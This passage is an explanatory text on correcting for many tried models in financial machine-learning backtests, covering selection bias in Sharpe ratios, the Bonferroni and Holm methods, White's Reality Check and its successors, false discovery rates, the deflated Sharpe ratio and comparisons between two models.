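This is the Gumbel distribution. Its mean gives the approximation that Bailey and colleagues use:

$$E[\max t] \approx a + \gamma\,b$$

where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For 100 strategies, $a$ is 2.326 and $a + b$ is 2.680, so $b$ is 0.354 and the expected best t-statistic is 2.53. With ten years of data, that corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.53/√10, or 0.80.

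| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best t-statistic | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 10 years | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 1.66 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.03 | 0.59 |

Chance inflates the best result most when the return history is short. With one year of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio from ten trials is 1.57, while with five years it takes 45 trials for the expected best to reach 1.

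The expected best grows slowly with the number of trials $N$ and stays below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. *MadEvolve* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites trading systems, compares its Sharpe ratios with this ceiling and concludes that luck is unlikely to explain them. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a formal correction for the number of trials.

NN4, the best of Gu and colleagues' twelve models, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over 30 years. The formula implies that you would need trillions of worthless strategies for the best one to do that well. The exact number means little because real returns aren't normal, but picking the luckiest of twelve models clearly can't explain the result. The three-variable regression's ratio of 0.61, however, is about what the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would have. Chance could therefore explain it if researchers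 had picked the regression's three characteristics from a large number because they did well in the same years.

### Correlated models count as fewer trials

Forecasting models are rarely independent. Gu and colleagues' five neural networks are trained on the same data, and their portfolios probably share many stocks. If two models always produce the same portfolio, testing both is no more likely to produce a lucky result than testing one.

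Suppose every pair of worthless models has the same correlation $\rho$ between their returns. Each t-statistic is then

$$t_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i$$

where $F$ is luck that all the models share and $u_i$ is the model's own luck. Picking a winner can't favour a high $F$, because every model has the same one. The expected best is therefore only $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent models. With twelve models and a correlation of 0.6, it falls from 1.66 to 1.05, the same as for about four independent models. A thousand variants with a correlation of 0.9 also count as about four.

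Shared luck can still make many models look good at once. Nine of Gu and colleagues' twelve value-weighted alphas are significant, while twelve worthless models would produce 0.6 significant alphas on average. That is strong evidence, but much weaker than nine independent alphas would provide, because these alphas are correlated.

Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and tried 8,800 overlapping monthly trading rules, which differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggers an exit and the direction of the bet. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A calculation that ignored the search gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero. If the rules had been independent, the expected best ratio would have been about 1.9. About 100 independent rules would be expected to produce a best ratio of 1.27, although a single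 simulation is only a rough guide.

### The winner's curse

Selection also exaggerates the performance of models with real merit. Suppose ten independent models all have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over ten years, the best performer will show a ratio of about 1.0 on average, with luck adding the extra 0.5. An investor who then follows that model should still expect only 0.5. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

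When the models differ in merit, the one with the highest measured ratio may not even be the best, as *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out. If the true ratios are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the measurement errors are independent with variance $s^2$, the best estimate of a model's true ratio is

$$E[SR_{true}] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(SR_{measured} - m)$$

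The noisier the measurements, the closer the estimate is to the group average. The twelve value-weighted Sharpe ratios in Gu and colleagues' study have a mean of 0.93 and a variance of 0.081. Sampling error over 30 years has a variance of about 1/30, or 0.033, which leaves 0.048, or 0.59 of the total, for real differences. The estimate for NN4 therefore keeps 0.59 of its distance from the mean and falls from 1.35 to 1.18. This correction is probably too large. The models have much of their sampling error in common, so the differences between them are more reliable than the calculation assumes.

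### Choosing on test data

An out-of-sample test reveals when a model has fitted the noise in its training data, but it doesn't correct for a researcher running many such tests and keeping the best result. Suppose someone trains 100 worthless models on data up to 1986 and tests them all on 1987–2016. Each test is properly out-of-sample, yet the best model is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 over the test period, with a t-statistic of 2.53. By picking that model, the researcher uses the test period to fit one last setting, the choice of model, and so turns it into training data.

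The researcher could instead pick the model that did best in a validation period, 1975–1986, and test only that one on 1987–2016. Luck in the validation period doesn't carry over to the test period, so the chance of a false positive is 5% again. If all 100 models were tested, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.4%.

A hold-out test works only once. A researcher who changes the model after a disappointing result and tests it again is running a second trial on the same data. Bailey and colleagues criticise hold-out tests because the usual threshold does not account for how many models the researcher tried.

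Anyone who calls NN4 the best of Gu and colleagues' twelve models is using test data to choose a model. Switching each year to the model with the best validation R-squared avoids this, so that strategy's Sharpe ratio of 1.23 is a fairer estimate of what an investor could have achieved before costs than NN4's 1.35.

Automated searches can use up held-out data very quickly. In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) describe a commercial platform that evolves trading rules over 20 generations of 50 candidates by default. The platform can score every candidate on held-out data, but they warn that the winner is still the best of many noisy estimates, so it looks better than it is.

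Researchers can't easily replace a test period they have used up, because collecting another 30 years of monthly returns takes 30 years. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, call data availability a crucial limitation of machine learning in finance.

### Searching data with nothing to find

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measured how often searches succeed when there is nothing to predict. Each simulation had 2,520 trading days (about ten years) of random returns with a true mean of zero. The search picked the strategy with the largest t-statistic, ignoring its sign, in a selection period. It then tested that strategy on later data. These are the results of 1,000 simulations for each number of strategies:

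| Strategies tried | Average t-statistic of the winner | Winner significant at the 5% level | Winner's average t-statistic on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 100.0% | 0.80 |

The winners look better and better in the selection period but not afterwards. Their average absolute t-statistic on later data stays near 0.8, which is the average for a worthless strategy.

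Nikolopoulos also ran more realistic searches with 400 configurations each. To allow for correlation, he estimated the effective number of independent trials as

$$K_{eff} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of configurations and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of configurations $i$ and $j$. The last column below is calculated from the false-positive rate, using the same arithmetic as for the twelve tests.

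| Search | False positives in the selection period | False positives on later data | Estimated effective trials | Independent trials that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random signals | 100.0% | 6.6% | 400 | 400 (by design) |
| Boosted trees | 88.2% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 42 |
| Trend-following rules | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.9 | 20 |
| Elastic net | 35.8% | 5.4% | 1.7 | 9 |

The estimate is far too low for the last three searches. If tuning boosted trees amounted to three trials, it would produce a false positive about 14% of the time, not 88%. One reason is that the formula treats moderately correlated strategies almost as duplicates, although much of the luck in each is independent of the others. Another is that boosted trees can fit the noise in the selection period, which inflates the result of even a single trial.

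Trading rules can also make similar forecasts produce different returns. In simulations of 1,000 forecasts with a correlation of 0.9, trading only on forecasts beyond a threshold raised the best performer's average t-statistic from 1.82 to as much as 2.66. Sorting stocks into tenths also applies a kind of threshold, so chance may affect the models' returns less similarly than their forecasts suggest.

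All four searches had false-positive rates close to 5% on later data. But testing on later data can still give misleading results. When Nikolopoulos added the bounce between bid and ask quotes to the simulated prices, a strategy that bet against the previous day's return was significant in every simulation, even on later data. Such tests can also miss weak patterns. In simulations where large daily moves were followed by further moves in the same direction, averaging 5% of the original move, tests on later data detected the pattern only 16% of the time.

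These simulations show what a search can produce, but not how many published results are false. The suspected problem did not appear in two of the paper's three case studies with real data.

### Sorting on a characteristic that others have found

Data snooping can affect even a researcher who runs a single test, because others may already have searched the same data. Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, studied the effect of sorting stocks on a characteristic that earlier work had linked to returns.

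Suppose every stock has a true alpha of zero, so the estimated alphas are entirely error. If stocks are sorted into groups by a characteristic unrelated to these errors, the errors tend to cancel out within each group. But researchers may have noticed the characteristic because it happened to correlate with the errors. Sorting on it then puts the positive errors at one end and the negative errors at the other. Adding more stocks to each group averages away the rest of the noise, but not this bias.

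The formula for the spread between the top and bottom tenths shows how large the effect can be. If the correlation between the characteristic and the errors is $\rho$, and the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected gap in estimated alpha is $3.51\,\rho\,s$. With $n$ stocks in each group and independent errors, its standard error is about $s\sqrt{2/n}$, so

$$t \approx 3.51\,\rho\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

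If a characteristic has a correlation of 0.1 with estimated alphas, and 2,500 stocks are split into groups of 250, the expected t-statistic is 3.9, even though no stock has any true alpha and the characteristic explains only 1% of the variation in estimated alphas.

Lo and MacKinlay calculated the effect on a joint test of all the groups. With the same correlation of 0.1 and 50 groups of 50 stocks, a test at the 5% level gave a false positive 66.9% of the time. In simulations with 60 months of returns and ten groups of 100 stocks, the rate was 36.7%. The bias is smaller when stocks' errors are correlated, because averaging then removes less noise. When the characteristic explained about 5% of the variation, correlated errors lowered the false positive rate from 99.7% to 82.0%.

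They also showed how an innocent search could create such a correlation. Suppose a researcher considers 50 characteristics unrelated to returns and picks the one with the highest squared correlation with the estimated alphas. With 25 stocks, this choice raises the expected squared correlation by 20.5 percentage points. With 500 stocks it adds only 1.1 points, but the examples above show that 1% can be enough to distort a test.

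Lo and MacKinlay took their real example from a 1988 study by Bruce Lehmann and David Modest, which tested a 15-factor model on five portfolios sorted by company size. The usual p-value was 0.00014, strong evidence against the model. When Lo and MacKinlay allowed for the known correlation between size and estimated alphas, the p-value rose to 1.000. It was still 0.298 when they counted only a quarter of the squared correlation.

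The correction assumes that the correlation it removes is spurious. If small companies really do earn higher returns than the model predicts, sorting on size is a good way to detect that, and the correction discards real evidence. Lo and MacKinlay acknowledge that we can't tell from the data alone which explanation is right. They suggest looking for an economic reason why the characteristic should matter, or choosing it now and testing it on ten years of new data.

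Researchers had published the size, book-to-market and momentum patterns by 1993, so most of Gu and colleagues' test period counts as new data for those patterns. But researchers did not publish the asset-growth pattern until 2008, so returns from the first two-thirds of the test period could have contributed to its discovery. A model that uses asset growth as a predictor may therefore look too good in those years, even if its training data end before the test begins.

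## Which tests correct for trying many models?

Tests that correct for trying many models differ mainly in which error rate they limit. Bonferroni's method, Holm's method, White's Reality Check and its two successors limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting are newer measures that apply to the model selected by a search.

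### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twelve tests at the 5% level, a p-value must be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which means a t-statistic beyond ±2.87. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive among the twelve tests is at most 5%, however the models are correlated.

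Nine of the twelve value-weighted alphas in the study by Gu and colleagues have t-statistics above 1.96, and eight of those also exceed the Bonferroni threshold. The three-variable regression falls short of it at 2.76, and principal components regression barely exceeds it at 2.89.

Sture Holm published a less strict version in 1979. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/12, the second with 0.05/11, the third with 0.05/10 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The five neural networks and the random forest easily pass the first six comparisons. The next four are:

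| Rank | Model | t-statistic | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Boosted trees | 3.11 | 0.0019 | 0.0083 | Pass |
| 8 | Principal components regression | 2.89 | 0.0039 | 0.0100 | Pass |
| 9 | Three-variable regression | 2.76 | 0.0058 | 0.0125 | Pass |
| 10 | Generalised linear model | 1.68 | 0.0930 | 0.0167 | Fail |

Under Holm's method, the ninth alpha is therefore significant again. The looser limits still keep the chance that any worthless model passes to at most 5%. Suppose four of the twelve models are worthless. Before the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most eight other models, so the limit is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four has a p-value below 0.05/4 is at most 5%.

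Both methods allow for the worst possible pattern of correlation, so they are too strict when the models are similar. If all twelve portfolios were identical, there would be only one test, and the ordinary hurdle of 1.96 would be enough. The right hurdle for the best of these alphas is between 1.96 and 2.87. The methods become more excessively strict as the number of models grows. With 40 models, each p-value has to be below 0.00125, a level that Corradi and Distaso (2010) call very conservative in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*.

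The calculation also omits every model that researchers tried but did not report, which is a more serious problem. Gu and colleagues left the ordinary regression on all 920 predictors out of their portfolio tests. Counting it as a thirteenth test would raise the Bonferroni threshold to 2.89, exactly the t-statistic of principal components regression. Dividing 0.05 by a result's p-value gives the number of tests for which it would stay significant under the Bonferroni correction. That number is about 26 for boosted trees, 640 for the random forest, 17,000 for the one-layer network and many millions for NN4. The largest numbers depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, which describes extreme returns badly. Unreported trials could easily explain the weaker alphas, but not NN4's.

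Settings tuned on validation data don't count as extra trials. When the number of trials is unknown, as in the published literature, researchers disagree about how high the hurdle for significance should be.

### White's Reality Check

Halbert White published the Reality Check in 2000. Its null hypothesis is that even the best of the models is no better than a benchmark:

$$H_0: \max_k E[d_k] \le 0$$

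Here $d_k$ is the return from model $k$ minus the benchmark's return. For a top-minus-bottom spread, the benchmark can simply be zero. The test has six steps:

1. Average each model's $d_{k,t}$ over the $n$ months of the test period, and record the largest result, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
2. Build an artificial history of the same length from blocks of consecutive months in the real one.
3. Calculate each model's average in the artificial history, $\bar d_k^*$, and subtract its average in the real history.
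4. Record the largest difference, $V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. *Technical Trading* (2014), a set of lecture notes on comparing forecasts, recommends at least 1,000 repetitions.
6. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which $V^*$ is larger than $V$.

The subtraction in step 3 simulates the case in which every model is exactly as good as the benchmark. Suppose two models actually earned 0.9% and 0.4% a month, and in one artificial history they earn 1.0% and 0.8%. The differences are 0.1 and 0.4 points, so the largest gain from luck is 0.4 points, less than the 0.9% that the better model actually earned. If the largest gain from luck exceeds 0.9 points in only 3% of the histories, the p-value is 0.03.

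Researchers usually draw the blocks with the stationary bootstrap, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano published in 1994. It starts at a random month. At each step, it moves to the next month of the real history with a probability of, say, 0.9, or jumps to a new random month with a probability of 0.1. After the last month of the history, it continues from the first. With these probabilities, the blocks last ten months on average, as in Patton and Timmermann's monotonicity test, and preserve most of the dependence over time.

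The bootstrap also keeps the correlation between models, because each draw takes a whole month of results for all the models. If the three-layer and four-layer networks both did well in one month, every artificial history that includes that month contains both gains. Two nearly identical models therefore do well by chance in the same histories, so adding the second hardly raises the maximum, whereas Bonferroni's method would count it as a full extra test.

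For alphas, the researcher draws the factor returns from the same months as the portfolio returns and reruns the regression in each artificial history. The test requires the monthly returns of every model, including the rejected ones, so a reader cannot run it from a published table of t-statistics.

### A century of trading rules

The best-known application is to technical trading rules, which turn past prices or trading volumes into decisions to buy or sell. Under a typical rule, an investor buys a stock index when it rises above its average over the last 50 days and sells it short when it falls below. In 1992 William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986 and found that all of them beat holding cash. But investors may have tried thousands of rules over the century and forgotten the ones that failed.

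Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tried to reconstruct that larger search. They combined the 26 rules with many others that investors had known during the period, for a total of 7,846. These are their results for the rule with the highest average return in each set of data:

| Data | Best rule's return per year | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
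|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

(The paper's introduction has a probability of nearly 12% for the Dow Jones in 1987–1996, but its tables have 0.341.)

Only the early profits remain significant after the correction. Viewed alone, the winning rule for 1987–1996 would have seemed strong evidence of skill, but a search this large would produce a winner at least as good by luck about a third of the time. The winner was also hardly a trading rule, since it made six trades in ten years and held the index on about 97% of the days when it had a position, during a strong rise in the market. When Sullivan and colleagues picked the rule with the best Sharpe ratio instead, the p-value for the same decade went from below 0.002 to 0.903.

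Bonferroni's method is uninformative for a search of this size. Multiplying 0.004 by 7,846 gives an upper bound of 31 on the p-value, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The Reality Check can give a more informative p-value because it accounts for the similarity between rules, many of which are close variants of one another.

The test's p-value can rise or fall as rules are added. In the data for 1915–1938, none of the first 500 rules improved on an early leader, and the p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.097. Adding a rule that earned 20% a year then reduced the p-value to below 0.002.

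Even a p-value below 0.002 leaves other explanations open. The rule with the best record up to 1986, which compared the index with its five-day average, earned only 2.8% a year over the next decade, with a p-value of 0.322. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that cheaper computing and trading may have made the market more efficient. Or investors may never have been able to collect the early profits. Over the full century, the five-day rule traded 63 times a year, and a cost of 0.27% per trade would have eliminated its profit. Some closing prices may also have been out of date, and the Reality Check corrects for the number of rules but not for prices at which nobody could have traded. When the researchers delayed every trade by a day, the best rule's return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year, and the best Sharpe ratio had a Reality Check p-value of 0.26.

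### How poor models weaken the Reality Check

The Reality Check treats every model as if it were as good as the benchmark, even one that has lost money for decades. Suppose one model truly matches the benchmark, another is far worse, and their results are independent, each with a standard error of one. The bad model has almost no chance of producing the best result, so the correct 5% critical value is 1.645, the same as for a single one-sided test, but the Reality Check uses 1.95. Corradi and Distaso point out that adding enough poor models can reduce the test's chance of detecting a good one to zero.

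Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, changes White's test in two ways. First, it divides each model's average by its standard error. White's test compares raw averages, so one very volatile model can set the threshold that all the others must exceed. In Hansen's two-model example, one model has a true advantage of two standard errors, while the other has no advantage and is twice as noisy. Dividing by the standard errors raises the chance of detecting the good model from about 15% to about 53%.

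The second change deals with the poor models. If a model's t-statistic is below

$$-\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$$

the artificial histories keep its poor average instead of raising it to the benchmark's level. With 360 months the limit is about −1.88. None of Gu and colleagues' twelve alphas is that bad, since the lowest t-statistic is the elastic net's −0.89, so this change would make no difference to them. It matters more when a computer generates thousands of models without any check on their quality.

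Hansen compared the tests in a simulation with 1,000 models and 200 observations, which *Technical Trading* reproduces. In one version, a single model beat the benchmark and the rest matched it. White's test detected the good model 72% of the time and Hansen's 94%. In another version, many of the other models were much worse than the benchmark. White's test detected the good model only 0.5% of the time and Hansen's 96%. Most of the improvement came from the standard errors, which alone raised the success rate to 89%.

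White's test can be slightly more powerful than Hansen's when all the models are equally noisy. In the same simulations, Hansen's test also gave false positives 6.2% of the time when every model matched the benchmark, a little more than the intended 5%.

### Finding more than one good model

White's and Hansen's tests can only show that at least one model beats the benchmark. A researcher with twelve models usually wants to know which ones do. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method, also from 2005, identifies them:

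1. Calculate a t-statistic for every model.
2. Use the bootstrap to find the hurdle that the luckiest model would clear in only 5% of artificial histories.
3. Accept every model above the hurdle.
4. Remove the accepted models and calculate a new hurdle for the rest.
5. Repeat until no more models pass.

Romano and Wolf's stepwise test uses lower critical values in later steps because fewer models remain that could pass by chance. Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's in the same way, but Romano and Wolf's test also accounts for the correlation between models, which it estimates from the data.

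Their example used 105 hedge funds with complete records from January 1992 to March 2004, and the safe interest rate as the benchmark. When they compared raw average returns, they could not identify any fund that beat the benchmark. The largest standard error of a fund's average return was 22 times the smallest, which pushed the common threshold too high. When they compared t-statistics instead, six funds passed in the first round and a seventh in the second. The fund with the highest average return was not among the seven.

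The seventh fund had a t-statistic of 5.24 but did not clear the first hurdle, although Bonferroni's hurdle for 105 one-sided tests would have been only about 3.3. The first hurdle was probably higher because hedge fund returns include occasional extreme losses and are correlated from month to month, which makes t-statistics far from zero more common than the normal distribution implies. Bonferroni's method is conservative only if its p-values are correct.

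(A related procedure, the model confidence set, needs no benchmark because it compares the models with one another.)

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Avoiding even one false positive becomes very demanding when there are hundreds of models. A fund that plans to combine 50 signals may not mind if two or three are worthless. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to control the false discovery rate instead. If $V$ is the number of false positives and $R$ is the total number of significant results, then

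$$FDR = E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

where the ratio counts as zero if nothing is significant. Their method ranks the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{K}\,\alpha$$

It then accepts the models in ranks 1 to $k$. Here is an invented list of ten p-values, with $\alpha$ at 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
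|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.610 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six of the p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first two models. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four, because rank 4 is the last rank where the p-value is within its limit, and the method accepts every model up to that rank. This includes the third model, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its own limit of 0.015.

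If all ten models were worthless, about 0.19 of them (10 × 0.019) would be expected to have p-values of 0.019 or less. Four models do, so the estimated share of false positives among those four is 0.19/4, or just under 5%.

This estimate is cautious because it treats all ten models as worthless, and some are probably good. John Storey proposed in 2002 estimating the share of worthless models from the large p-values. Worthless models have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half should be above 0.5. Two of the ten p-values are above 0.5, which suggests about four worthless models. With that estimate, the expected share of false positives among the first six models is 4 × 0.041/6, or 2.7%, and all six would pass. But ten p-values are far too few for this to be reliable. None of Gu and colleagues' twelve alphas has a p-value above 0.5, so the same method would imply that none of their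 models is worthless.

Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the same nine of those twelve alphas as Holm. The choice of method matters more when many results are close to the threshold.

One weakness is that Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes independent p-values. Corradi and Distaso note that Storey's later procedure can also let through too many false positives when all the models share a common correlation, as forecasting models often do. Another is that the false discovery rate is only an average across samples. If twelve worthless models have identical returns, a test at the 5% level finds none of them significant in 95% of samples and all of them significant in the other 5%. The false discovery rate is then 5%, even though every discovery is false.

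### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the highest one that luck would be expected to produce:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR_0}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\left[1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(\gamma_4 - 1)\,\widehat{SR}^2 - \gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}\right]$$

$\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's monthly Sharpe ratio (not annualised), $T$ is the number of months and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $SR_0$ is the luck hurdle, which equals the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials times the expected highest t-statistic of that many worthless strategies. The standard error of the winner's Sharpe ratio, $s$, allows for non-normal returns through their skewness $\gamma_3$, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and their kurtosis $\gamma_4$, which is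 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme months are common. The usual requirement is a value above 0.95.

NN4's monthly Sharpe ratio is 2.26/5.80, or 0.390. The twelve models' monthly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.082, and the expected highest t-statistic of twelve worthless strategies is 1.66, so $SR_0$ is 0.136. If returns are normal, the expression inside $\Phi$ is 4.6 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is above 0.999.

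If Gu and colleagues had tried 1,000 models with the same spread of Sharpe ratios, $SR_0$ would rise to 0.268 and the deflated ratio would fall to 0.987. NN4 once lost 33% in a month, so its returns are clearly not normal. With an assumed skewness of −1 and kurtosis of 10, the deflated ratio would fall further to 0.960, which only just passes.

A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.96 does not mean that the strategy has a 96% probability of working, and a threshold of 0.95 does not produce false positives 5% of the time. With 100 independent worthless strategies and normal returns, the expected highest t-statistic is 2.53. To pass the 0.95 threshold, the best strategy must exceed this by 1.645, which requires a t-statistic of about 4.17. The chance that any of the 100 does so is only about 0.15%. The one-sided Bonferroni threshold at the 5% level would be 3.29.

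The formula also treats all the variation between trials as luck, so the hurdle is too high if some models really are better than others. Leaving failed attempts out of the count of trials makes it too low. The formula requires the number of independent trials, which is hard to determine when trials are correlated, and Nikolopoulos's simulations showed that a researcher can badly underestimate that number.

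### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues also proposed a way to judge the search itself. The probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the strategy with the best past results will do worse than the median strategy on other data. They estimate it by repeating the selection on many halves of the same history:

1. Put the returns of all the strategies in a table, with one row per month and one column per strategy.
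2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the selection data and keep the rest as test data. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. Find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection data, and look up its rank in the test data.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of blocks. The estimate is the share of cases in which the winner ranks in the bottom half.

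If the winner ranks in the bottom half in 1,287 of the 12,870 cases, the estimate is 10%, which means that the strategy selected on past performance usually continues to rank in the top half. An estimate near 50% means that past performance does not help predict which strategy will do better.

The probability of overfitting depends on how the strategies rank against each other, not on whether they are profitable. It would be near 50% for twelve equally good strategies, even if all of them made money, and it could be near zero for a group of losing strategies if one consistently lost less than the others. In many of the splits, the selection data come from later years than the test data, so the procedure does not imitate an investor who has only past data. It is most useful alongside a test of whether the winner beats a benchmark.

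### False positives in falling markets

Anghel (2022), in *When Multiple Testing Procedures Fail Under Extreme Data Snooping Pressure*, tried to find the point at which the Reality Check and Hansen's test fail. He applied 688,740 technical trading rules to 6,000 month-long simulated price histories in which there was nothing to predict. Testing only the luckiest rule gave a false positive 48% of the time on average. When he used the tests to account for all the rules, the rate fell to 2.4%, although it rose above 5% if he left out trading costs.

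Almost all of the remaining false positives came from samples in which the price happened to fall. The false positive rate in these samples averaged 4.7% but ranged from 2% to 24% depending on the test's setup. It exceeded 5% mainly in the tenth of samples with the lowest returns, where the price fell by roughly 10% or more in the month. Low volatility made the problem worse.

The cause is the benchmark, which was to buy the asset and hold it. Consider a rule that holds the asset for a share $p$ of the time and otherwise stays out of the market. Ignoring trading costs, its expected gain over the benchmark is

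$$E[d] = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)} - (1-p)\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rule's positions and the returns that follow, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the asset's return. The first term is forecasting skill. The second is positive whenever $\mu$ is negative, even for a rule with no skill. If the price falls by 4% a month, a rule that is out of the market half the time, at random, beats the benchmark by 2 points. With hundreds of thousands of rules, some will have been out of the market for most of any decline.

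Anghel estimates that a t-statistic of 3.85 is needed to keep false positives at 5% in falling samples, about twice the value needed in rising ones. Samples of one and four years also produced too many false positives when returns were lowest, and a test that controls a version of the false discovery rate did worse.

These results are less damaging than the paper's title suggests. A 5% test should reject a true null hypothesis in at most 5% of all samples, not of every group of samples chosen afterwards, and the average rate was well below 5%. The danger is for researchers who choose to study a crash. Anghel also simulated ten-year histories with a true downward trend of 20% a year and counted the significant results as false. But rules that stay out of such a market do beat holding the asset, so rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, although it would be a mistake to call the result forecasting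 skill.

A factor regression removes most of this problem for stock portfolios. A rule that is in the market at random half the time has a market loading of about 0.5, and its expected alpha is zero whether the market rises or falls.

### The methods compared

| Method | Error controlled | Inputs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | p-values and the number of tests | Too strict when models are similar |
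| Holm | Family-wise error rate | All the p-values | Still ignores correlation between models |
| White's Reality Check | Chance of wrongly finding that the best model beats the benchmark | Returns of every model and the benchmark | Poor or noisy models hide good ones |
| Hansen's test | Same as the Reality Check | Same as the Reality Check | Does not show which other models are good |
| Romano and Wolf's stepwise method | Family-wise error rate | Same as the Reality Check | Can miss good models when there are many candidates |
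| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | All the p-values | Original proof assumes independence, and the rate is only an average |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | No exact error rate | The winner's returns, the number of independent trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios | Depends on a number of trials that is hard to know |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | None; estimates how often the winner falls below the median | Returns of every strategy | Measures ranking, not profit |

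## Is the winning model better than the runner-up?

Often the data don't show whether the winning model is better than the runner-up. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the four-layer network NN4 had the highest value-weighted Sharpe ratio, 1.35, and the three-layer network came second with 1.20. Both ratios are far above zero, but thirty years of returns are not enough to establish that one network is better than the other. A researcher who wants to claim that has to test the difference between the two ratios.

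### Significant for one model, not for the other

A common mistake is to find a significant alpha for one model, an insignificant alpha for another, and declare the first model better. Principal components regression had an alpha of 0.62% a month with a t-statistic of 2.89, while partial least squares had 0.24% with a t-statistic of 1.09. But those t-statistics compare each alpha with zero, not with the other alpha. The standard error of the difference is

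$$SE(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\,s_1 s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two alphas (about 0.21% and 0.22% here) and $\rho$ is the correlation between their estimation errors. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the difference of 0.38 points has a t-statistic of only 1.7. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the t-statistic is 2.3. So the difference may or may not be significant, and the separate t-statistics can't settle it.

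The test is easy with the monthly returns. The researcher subtracts one portfolio's return from the other's each month and regresses the difference on the factors. The intercept is the difference between the two alphas, and its standard error allows for the correlation between the two portfolios' returns.

### Comparing two Sharpe ratios

J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie published a test for the difference between two Sharpe ratios in 1981, and Christoph Memmel corrected their formula in 2003. The standard error of the difference is

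$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left[2 - 2\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(SR_1^2 + SR_2^2 - 2\,SR_1 SR_2\,\rho^2\right)\right]}$$

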